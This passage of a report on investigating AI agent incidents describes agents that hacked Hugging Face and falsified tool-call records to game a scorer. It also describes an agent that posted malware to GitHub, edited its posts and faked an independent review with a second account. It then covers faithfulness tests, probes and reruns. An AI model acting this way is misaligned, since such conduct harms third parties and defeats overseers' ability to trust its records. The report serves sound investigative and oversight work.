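The team assumed that every transcript entry between two such moments took equally long. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:20 at entry 240. Entry 210 is a quarter of the way between them, so the estimate is 14:05. But if a download between entries 200 and 210 took 15 minutes, the agent reached entry 210 at about 14:16.

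To measure such errors, the team hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two, repeating this about 139,000 times. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. However, the known times came in clusters, so the test mostly covered places where estimating was easy.

The team therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were moments when an agent saw the time, and the team's figures for these were right to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the team's estimates were right to within a few minutes. This is reassuring, but ten is a small sample, and by the calculation used for the messages, up to 26% of all estimates could be further off.

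These times are accurate enough to chart activity by the hour, but not to determine which of two agents acted first when they acted a minute apart.

### When models read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, for most of the reading. The model went through the whole collection twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or deleting messages. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated examples along with a random selection and wrote reports.

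This would have cost about $400,000 at list prices, or roughly $300 per transcript, but OpenAI provided it for free. The model wrote well over a thousand pages, and the team had little time to read the results of three of the twelve searches, so delegating the work only partly solved the problem of having too much to read.

The AI analysts also made mistakes that a careful person probably would have avoided. One missed a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

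Charitable readings are harder to catch, because the facts in them may be correct. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the team asked another analyst to review the case, it replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

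About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that Wijk and colleagues used to analyse the transcripts. They saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, readers asked why the team had not used another developer's model. OpenAI would presumably have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face had already used an open-weight model to analyse its logs. Even if the second model had been weaker, the team could have used its disagreements with the first to choose which passages to read themselves.

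### Testing a scanner before trusting it

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do such work more systematically. It uses "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, from a keyword search to a language model with detailed instructions. An analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis, collects the logs in a database and reads some of them. The analyst then turns the general question into measurable signs, builds a scanner for them and validates it before using the results.

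Their example is a cybersecurity test on which models had scored surprisingly badly. In some transcripts, the models seemed to be refusing to do the tasks. The researchers searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", which turned up a few refusals but missed others with different wording. They therefore had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. At first this model sometimes continued the task in a transcript instead of grading the transcript, so they made its instructions clearer.

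To validate a scanner, an analyst compares its answers with labels from a person who has read the same transcripts. Simple accuracy can mislead when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 transcripts contain a false entry. A scanner that never flags anything is right about 90 of them and useless. A better scanner flags 12 transcripts, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%. The F1 score combines the two:

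F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

The refusal scanner achieved an F1 score of 0.998, but it isn't clear which model it used, because Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. A refusal is also much easier to recognise than an attack that an agent has described as routine maintenance.

Some of their advice applies directly to the OpenAI case. A scanner should quote the passage it bases its answer on, since models sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. Models can also favour text written by themselves or by similar models, so an analyst should measure this bias. Somebody also has to read a sample of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag. If they carefully read 100 of these and found nothing, up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain the behaviour.

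Investigators often want to find the step where a run went wrong, which is harder than sorting whole transcripts. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark Who&When, which contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) used a model to assess whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure. This raised step accuracy to 47% on automatically built systems and 29% on hand-built ones.

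Today's models would probably do better. But the logs in the benchmark are far shorter than the transcripts from July, and each log has one agreed answer. An attack by hundreds of agents may have no single decisive step. The steps a model picks are therefore best used as places for a person to start reading.

### Missing and false records

At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls, and all those the team noticed were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the team's scanner missed some cases they knew about from other evidence, including one involving the agent that had founded the board. An earlier search for deception in general had missed all the falsified records. The team discovered them while following up on that search and then built the scanner to look for them.

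Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that a large falsification went unnoticed, because the agents would have had to progress from crude tests to perfect concealment, and the team would expect to have seen some attempts in between. This is a reasonable argument, but it would be stronger if the team had searched the board thoroughly for messages about such attempts.

Some agents also edited log files in their own containers. These edits did not affect the transcripts the team read, because OpenAI recorded those by a separate mechanism.

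The board's contents are harder to verify. In the transcripts up to 13 July, the team found agents that tried to delete or change messages but none that succeeded. But OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough access to alter it. The team had no transcripts from 19 July. It considers major changes unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them, but it can't rule them out.

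Missing records can mislead an investigator even when the agent doesn't intend to. The team estimated that container resets erased the records of 3 to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. An agent may have learned a password during one of these gaps, and its transcript would then make it look as if it had guessed the password.

### From "the model said so" to independent confirmation

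Because any single record may be false or incomplete, an investigator should say how well each claim is supported. The table grades the evidence for one claim, that the agents lost their access to Hugging Face on 13 July:

| Grade | Evidence for the claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model said so | An agent wrote on the board that a Hugging Face credential had become invalid | The agent was mistaken, or the statement was false |
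| 2. The transcript agrees | The agent's transcript shows that it had found the credential invalid | The record of the tool call was falsified |
| 3. Several agents' records agree | Other agents also noticed that they had lost access | The agents relied on each other's messages, or had a fault in common |
| 4. An outside source agrees | Hugging Face reports that it cut off the agents' access that day | Hugging Face gave the wrong date |
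| 5. Independently confirmed | Outside investigators compared the transcripts with Hugging Face's account and found that they agreed | The investigators knew the expected answer before they looked |

The step from the third grade to the fourth is the most important because corroboration begins there. A falsified tool call can easily reach the second grade, and agents that share a message board can raise a false claim to the third by repeating it. But Hugging Face's staff knew when they had revoked the credentials, regardless of what the agents had written. They also published their account before the outside investigators began work, without having seen OpenAI's transcripts.

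An investigator should grade each claim separately, even when several rest on the same entry. A message on the board is excellent evidence that somebody posted it, but it may be poor evidence that what it says is true. Not every claim needs the top grade. The agents' own records may be enough to show what they discussed, but to show that they stole a company's data, the investigator needs that company's logs or another source outside the agents' control.

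### An agent that supplied its own witness

A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and experts who read the transcripts. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the internet in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

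In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where developers share code. After somebody objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also used a second account to declare that it had reviewed the code and found no malware, then used the first account to thank the second for "the independent verification". A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows this exchange.

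The transcript showed that the same agent wrote both statements, so they deserved no more than the lowest grade. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent would delay the second post by a few minutes to make it look like independent feedback. Anyone who saw only the GitHub page might have taken the agreement between the two accounts for corroboration.

The independent corroboration came from people outside the institute, who did not rely on anything the agent had written about the code. According to SC Media, the person who had raised the alarm ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. A developer of the project also found that the code contained malware, and closed the proposal.

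Account names were also unreliable because the agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. An investigator who assumed that each account belonged to a single run would have attributed some actions to the wrong agent.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sees the edited posts as a new problem for investigators because the agent had helped to write and revise the record. Investigators usually treat records as by-products of the conduct they are examining. The firm advises organisations to consider whether an agent needs write access to systems that may later serve as evidence and, if it does, to keep an unchangeable log elsewhere. It also suggests choosing one important task that an agent performs and trying to reconstruct from the records alone what instructions the agent had, whom it contacted and which actions needed approval.

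The institute's own evidence is also limited, because the model companies had given it only summaries of the agents' reasoning, which may be less faithful than the original text. The remark about timing the second post comes from one of these summaries. The posts support it, since the second account did post as an apparently independent reviewer, but they can't confirm the model's original wording.

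Anthropic had an advantage when it searched 141,006 of its past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, because it had the full reasoning. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the search found intrusions into three organisations' systems, which none of them had noticed. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic would have missed it if it had deleted transcripts after 30 days.

### What outsiders could see and publish

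OpenAI decided which period the METR and Redwood team could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. The official period began on 26 June, but the team saw only one transcript from before the board was wiped on 6 July. The scope excluded the agents' earlier activity during training, their later break-ins at OpenAI, how the behaviour had arisen, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

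OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed some figures and details of how the main model was trained. It allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the team had to paraphrase the rest. The team states at the top of its report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the team on this, though the team could have used the same statement to say that something important was missing.

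Commenters on LessWrong were divided. One objected that the team was too small, asked questions that were too narrow, and couldn't run the main model. Another argued that an investigation can't be called independent if OpenAI controls the text, the data and any future invitation. A third pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate.

The last point matters because the second and third visits changed the findings. Without them, the team would have known about less than a third of the activity and would not have learned about the falsified records. But it was OpenAI's choice to extend the invitation. The team members admit that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by the thought that their report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions. The criticism therefore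 applies mainly to what they could not examine. It gives little reason to doubt the numbers they published, many of which are accompanied by an explanation of how they might be wrong.

Access was already widening before the attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' full reasoning. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. In August, OpenAI could remove information from the team's report.

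Outside investigators already working inside a company when an incident began could ask it to save a message board before anyone cleared it. They would also know the company's systems well enough to notice when a set of transcripts was incomplete, which took the August team two visits. But as long as access is voluntary, the company chooses the investigators and sets the terms. One of the critics on LessWrong wants a law that gives investigators the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and compels companies to cooperate after serious incidents. Such a law would matter most at companies that haven't invited any investigators.

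## Inferring motive from stated reasoning and the model's internals

A complete and accurate transcript may not show why an agent acted as it did, and the right response depends on the reason. If an operator told the agent to spread, investigators need to look at the operator. If the agent followed a message it had come across, other agents may read the same message. If the agent was trying to get past an obstacle in its task, changing the task may be enough. But if training gave the model a lasting tendency to break into machines, every agent that runs on that model may have it.

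Investigators can look for the reason an agent spread in the text the model wrote before acting or, if they have the weights, in the model's activations as it runs. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, so it helps to work out what each possible explanation predicts before examining them.

### Four explanations of one login

Suppose that an agent finds a password in a file and uses it to log in to a second machine.

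| Explanation | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator instructed it | An earlier order that covers the second machine | Instructions that forbid the login or concern something else |
| Text that the agent read induced it | A web page, file or message that suggests the login, shortly before it happens | The agent planned the login before reading the text, or agents that never read it do the same |
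| It was a means to an assigned task | An obstacle in the task, and a reason to expect help on the second machine | Agents with easy tasks do it just as often, or the agent carries on after finishing |
| It reflects a lasting disposition | Similar acts by the same model in unrelated tasks, without any suggestion | The behaviour disappears when the circumstances change |

Investigators can easily rule out some explanations by checking the order of events. A message the agent read at 14:10 can't explain a plan it wrote at 14:00. A disposition is much harder to establish, because it concerns what the model would do in many situations and a transcript covers only one.

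Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, a model's tendency to probe its surroundings may show only when its task is blocked and a message points to a password. Messages from other agents are a borderline case, since an agent may treat them as orders. They count as text that the agent read, because the other agents had no authority to give it orders.

### Why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

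The operator's instructions can't explain the July 2026 attack. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions for ExploitGym told each agent to use one specific weakness in one target program and warned that it would fail if it did anything else.

To learn the agents' own reasons, the team had an AI analyst read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, from about 8:00 to 9:00 on 11 July. The analyst tagged every motive it found in their reasoning. The "scorer" is the software that would grade the agents' work.

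| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, so the average agent had nearly four motives. When the analyst had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they think the boundary between these two motives is blurred.

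Even perfect tags would not be enough to explain why agents joined, because the analyst read only transcripts of agents that did. If the few agents that stayed out were just as interested in the scorer, that interest can't explain why the others joined. A comparison group would have made the table much more informative.

The choice of tasks discussed on the message board is better evidence for the link to the assigned task, because it doesn't depend on what the agents wrote about their motives. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

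The agents' reasoning, unlike the figure, explains why they broke into another company even though, within hours of founding the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. An investigator who inferred the purpose of the attack from what it could achieve would have missed this false belief.

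Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. One had a large budget left and hesitated, but after other agents urged it on, it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." These cases don't fit a narrow version of the means-to-a-task explanation, in which each agent aims only to pass its own test.

The messages evidently mattered too. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. The share then rose quickly to over 90%. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. But messages can't explain the behavior of the agent that founded the main board. It didn't know about an earlier board, and it asked for help after concluding that its task was impossible.

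In a scan of 10 to 30 transcripts, the team often found agents acknowledging that the attack was outside their task, so a misunderstanding is unlikely. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Across all the transcripts, the team found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

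The best evidence of a lasting disposition comes from training. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the runs that contributed to the main model, and that forbidden probing of the surrounding systems also increased in at least one of them. Some of this behaviour earned a reward. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, although the interface offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive score. However, the setting also mattered a great deal. In a later test, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its products.

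The most plausible account is that the agents began looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible, and that the message board turned this search into an attack by hundreds of agents. Training probably made both steps more likely, but the transcripts of one incident can't show by how much.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Much of this account relies on the reasoning the agents wrote before they acted. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the model's answer.

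The best-known test is in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a pattern in earlier answers and information that the model appeared to have obtained improperly.

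*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so an investigator shouldn't trust an explanation just because it is detailed.

Young then ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

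These rates determine how much an investigator can conclude from silence. Suppose that a message influenced half of all agents in some incident, and that agents it didn't influence never mention it. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention the message, the chance that the message influenced it is:

| Share of influenced agents that mention the message | Chance of influence, given silence |
|---|---|
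| 25% | 43% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 90% | 9% |

In the first row, 37.5 of every 100 agents are influenced but silent, and 50 are uninfluenced and silent, so the chance that a silent agent was influenced is 37.5/87.5, or about 43%. That is only slightly below the original 50%. If the model disclosed influence as often as the best one in Young's test, silence would be fairly good evidence that the agent was not influenced. An investigator therefore needs the disclosure rate for the model in question, and that rate depends on how cases are classified. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

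Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A harness that saves an agent's closing report but discards its reasoning may therefore lose most of the admissions.

Models can also give misleading reasons without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be a justification for an answer the model reached some other way. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

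### Influences that arrive through a tool

Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message. Agents also take in text from files, web pages and other agents, usually through tool calls. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether the hint's location makes a difference (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026).

Researchers asked 15 open-weight models for a view on an issue and included a clue to the user's preference, such as a political leaning. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers counted a case only if the model took no firm position without the clue. They then checked whether its answer followed the preference and whether its reasoning recorded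 a decision to do so.

Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the preference, and the reasoning records the decision in 30 of those 50. The recording rate is 30/50, or 60%. The other 20 answers are silent adoptions, which make up 20% of all 100 answers.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent adoption was also more common with tool results in every model, by 3 to 21 points. Recording rates were lower with raw material than with summaries. Instructing the models to name their sources narrowed the gap in silent adoption for seven models but widened it for four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for clues in the user's message.

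This suggests that reasoning tends to understate the influence of text the agent read, so the figure of 25 out of 100 for the tag on assignments from other agents could be too low. But the experiment concerned opinions, and the researchers had written the single tool call in advance. An agent working for days on instructions from a message board may refer to them much more often to keep track of what it is doing. An investigator should therefore search the tool results for text that suggested the act, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

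### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

In July 2025, researchers from several leading laboratories and other organisations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). It argues that even incomplete reasoning can help catch misbehaviour, and distinguishes two reasons why a model might reveal its plans.

A model may write down its reasoning for two reasons. The first is necessity. Language models usually pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text, so during a long calculation they must write intermediate results into the text and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. The second is propensity, meaning that a model may write down its thoughts even when it could manage without them. Propensity is less dependable because training or a change of circumstances could remove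 it.

This distinction explains part of the difference between the hint experiments and the July attack. A model can follow a hint to answer C without writing anything about it, but coordinating an intrusion over several days takes a lot of planning. The agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the agents manipulated their reasoning to fool it. Still, when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, only some of the reasoning has to appear. An agent might write out the technical steps, which are hard, and leave out the motive, which may take no calculation.

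Reading a model's written reasoning may also be becoming less useful for inferring motive. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what developers have disclosed about their newest models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models. The agents in the July attack ran on earlier models, so investigators of the next large incident may have less written reasoning to examine.

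### Three ways to look inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. In real models each list contains thousands of numbers, but the examples below use two.

A linear probe is the simplest tool. Researchers collect activations from labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive statements, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for deceptive statements and (1, 2) for honest ones. The difference is (2, −1), so the probe multiplies the first number by 2 and subtracts the second. The deceptive average scores 5 and the honest average scores 0, so a threshold halfway between them is 2.5. A new activation of (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe flags it as deceptive.

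Such a probe could show that the model's state just before the login with the found password resembled its state in known cases of deception, but not what the deception was about. The probe might also have learned to detect something that merely accompanied deception in its training examples, such as a particular topic.

Researchers can build a sparse feature dictionary without choosing the trait in advance. They train a second, smaller network to rebuild each activation from a large stock of patterns, called features, while penalising it for using many at once. Then they label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. For example, a dictionary might have the features "password" (1, 0), "remote machine" (0, 1) and "grading" (1, 1). The activation (3, 3) could be three parts "password" plus three parts "remote machine", or three parts "grading". The penalty favours "grading"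 because that explanation uses only one feature.

A dictionary could reveal that features for grading or for instructions from other agents were active at the login, even though the written reasoning mentioned neither. But as the toy example shows, the same numbers can be described in more than one way, and the training method picks one description because it uses few features. The labels are also interpretations. A feature labelled "concealment" may be active because the agent is hiding something or because it is reading about someone else hiding something.

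An attribution graph traces how features lead to one output. Researchers replace parts of the model with an approximation built from features, run it on the recorded text, and calculate how much each feature contributed to later ones. They discard the weak links, and can suppress a feature in the original model to test whether the output changes as expected from the graph. Suppose the feature "task is blocked" has a strength of 2 and a connection of 2 to the feature that promotes the login, while "message recommends login" has a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.5. Multiplying strength by connection gives contributions of 4 and 1.5, so the blocked task mattered more.

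In principle, this tool is the best suited to choosing between the explanations. But it covers only one step at a time, and its approximation leaves part of the computation unexplained.

### What these tools have explained so far

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) includes a case in which an attribution graph contradicted a model's stated reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a value that would fit. An investigator would want this kind of finding, but the prompt was a few lines long, and the researchers reported that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

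In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. The probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment that came closer to an investigation. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting errors in the software that scored its answers, and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded, partly by using feature dictionaries. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed. Access clearly helped, but the training data may have helped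 as much as the tools did, and the researchers had planted the goal deliberately.

Anthropic has since used the tools on models before releasing them. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, reports features related to recognising artificial test situations. When researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on noticing that it was being tested.

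The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) used feature dictionaries to analyze actual incidents in which early versions of the model had taken forbidden actions and hidden them. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the relevant points, even where the written text was ambiguous. This makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it doesn't establish why the model took the forbidden action. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the model's weights.

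Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it could be used to reliably oversee agents. The later cases are encouraging, but they concern selected moments the developer already found suspicious. None explains a run of millions of tokens from beginning to end.

### The exact weights and the exact context

All three tools require the weights of the model version that acted. A dictionary trained on one model doesn't fit another, and a later version with the same public name may have different features. If the agent used an open-weight model, anyone who has identified the version can do the analysis. Otherwise, the investigator needs the developer's help.

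In the July case, OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, and after that even its own researchers couldn't use the model. This was a sensible precaution against another attack, and because the company kept the weights, someone could still examine them under strict controls.

The tools also need everything the model had in its context at that moment, including the system's instructions, tool descriptions, summaries of earlier text and full reasoning. The reasoning must be the original text, not a provider's summary of it. If a message is missing, the investigator will measure activations produced without it.

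The investigator can feed the recorded text through the model and read the activations at each point, without reproducing the model's random choices. False records needn't spoil this analysis. When agents in the July attack falsified the results of tool calls, the model read the same false results that appear in the transcripts. Those entries are unreliable evidence of what happened on the machine, but they accurately record the model's context.

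### When most transcripts are innocent

Suppose an investigator runs a probe on 1,300 transcripts to detect some trait, such as an intention to keep access after the task ends. The trait is present in 2% of the transcripts. The probe flags 95% of the transcripts with the trait and 1% of those without it. These numbers are invented, but the error rates resemble those in the Llama experiment.

| | Transcripts | Flagged |
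|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 26 | about 25 |
| Without the trait | 1,274 | about 13 |
| Total | 1,300 | about 38 |

About a third of the flagged transcripts lack the trait, although the probe flags only 1% of the transcripts that lack it. If the trait were ten times rarer, the probe would flag two or three transcripts that have it along with the same 13 that don't, and more than 80% of its flags would be wrong.

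The false-alarm rate may also be higher in practice. Researchers often measure it on ordinary conversations, while transcripts from a hacking test are full of passwords, disguises and traps unrelated to the agent's intentions. If the rate were 5% instead of 1%, the probe would flag about 64 innocent transcripts and still only 25 guilty ones.

Applying a probe to every action makes the problem worse. If each of the 1,300 transcripts contained 1,000 innocent actions, a false-alarm rate of 1% per action would produce 13,000 false flags. An investigator who then picked out the most alarming ones could build a convincing case against almost any agent.

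A second test can remove many of the false flags, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a probe and a scanner of the written reasoning both react to the word "steal", their agreement adds little evidence. Checking the network logs for later logins would be more independent. With only 38 flagged transcripts, people can also read the relevant passages.

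## Rerunning the agent to test what caused the behaviour

Transcripts and probes can suggest why an agent logged in to a second machine. An investigator who can still run the model can test that explanation by recreating the situation without the supposed cause and checking whether the agent still logs in.

### One run is one draw

Malware analysts do a simpler version of this experiment. They run a program in an isolated virtual machine and record what it does. Then they restore the machine from a snapshot, change one thing and run the program again. If the program does nothing until the analyst sets the clock a month ahead, the date was the trigger. One run per setting is usually enough, because a fixed program with the same inputs nearly always takes the same path.

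An agent can act differently each time it runs, even on the same input. If it logs in during the original run but not in a rerun where the investigator has deleted a message, the message may have influenced the login, or the difference may be due to chance.

Much of the variation between runs comes from sampling. A model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the next word starts a login with probability 0.3 and a question to the user with probability 0.7. The software adjusts these probabilities by raising each to the power of 1 divided by the temperature setting, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, they become 0.09 and 0.49 before rescaling, so the login happens about 16% of the time, and near zero it almost never happens. An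 investigator who sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable runs may therefore remove the behaviour under investigation.

Even at temperature zero, a hosted model can answer the same text differently, because computers round their sums and the order of addition affects the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each sum rounds down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two have nearly equal probabilities, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on that word.

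The agent's environment changes too. By the time of the rerun, a website may have new content, a password may no longer work, and other agents may have stopped responding. These changes add to the variation that Gruber and Hilgert saw in OpenClaw even under fixed conditions.

Replaying recorded tool results removes this last source of variation. The harness intercepts each tool call and returns the result from the original transcript instead of executing the call. This works only while the new run makes the same calls as the old one. Once the agent issues a command that isn't in the record, the investigator has to stop, invent a result or rebuild the original system. Stopping is enough if the investigator only wants to know what the agent does next.

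### Restoring the moment before the decision

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Restore everything that the model had in its context just before the decisive step, with the same model version, harness and settings.
2. Run it unchanged, for example 100 times, and count how often the behaviour occurs.
3. Change one factor, such as an instruction, a message from another agent or an impossible task, and run it another 100 times.
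4. Compare the two rates.

Investigators need the unchanged runs even though they already know that the agent logged in. People investigate a run because something went wrong in it, so the agent may rarely behave that way.

It also matters how far back the investigator goes. In this invented example, the investigator restores the same run at four points:

| Restored point | Reruns that end in the login |
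|---|---|
| Start of the task | 2% |
| After twenty failed attempts | 6% |
| After a message from another agent | 55% |
| After the agent has written a plan | 97% |

The jump suggests that the message was the deciding factor. If the investigator had started the reruns after the plan and deleted only the message, the rate would hardly have changed, because the plan repeats the idea. Deleting a message also shortens the context, so replacing it with a harmless message of similar length gives a better comparison.

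### How many runs are enough

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, the probability that it never appears in *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 runs.

| True rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An investigator who doesn't see the behaviour in 100 reruns can't conclude that the transcript is wrong or that the behaviour won't return. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026. A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs would appear about 20 times among 20,000 agents, and a single agent was enough to start the main message board.

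Comparing two rates needs more care. Suppose that the agent logs in 30 times out of 100 with a peer's message and 10 times out of 100 without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points.

The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from roughly 9 to 31 points. The message almost certainly raised the rate, but it could have added 10 points or 30. It wasn't the only cause, because the agent still logged in 10 times without it.

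The effect of one cause can depend on another. Suppose that when the task is solvable, the rates are 2% with the message and 1% without it. The message adds 20 percentage points when the task is impossible but only one when it is solvable. An investigator who tested the message only with the solvable task would have dismissed it, so it is worth running all four combinations of message and task.

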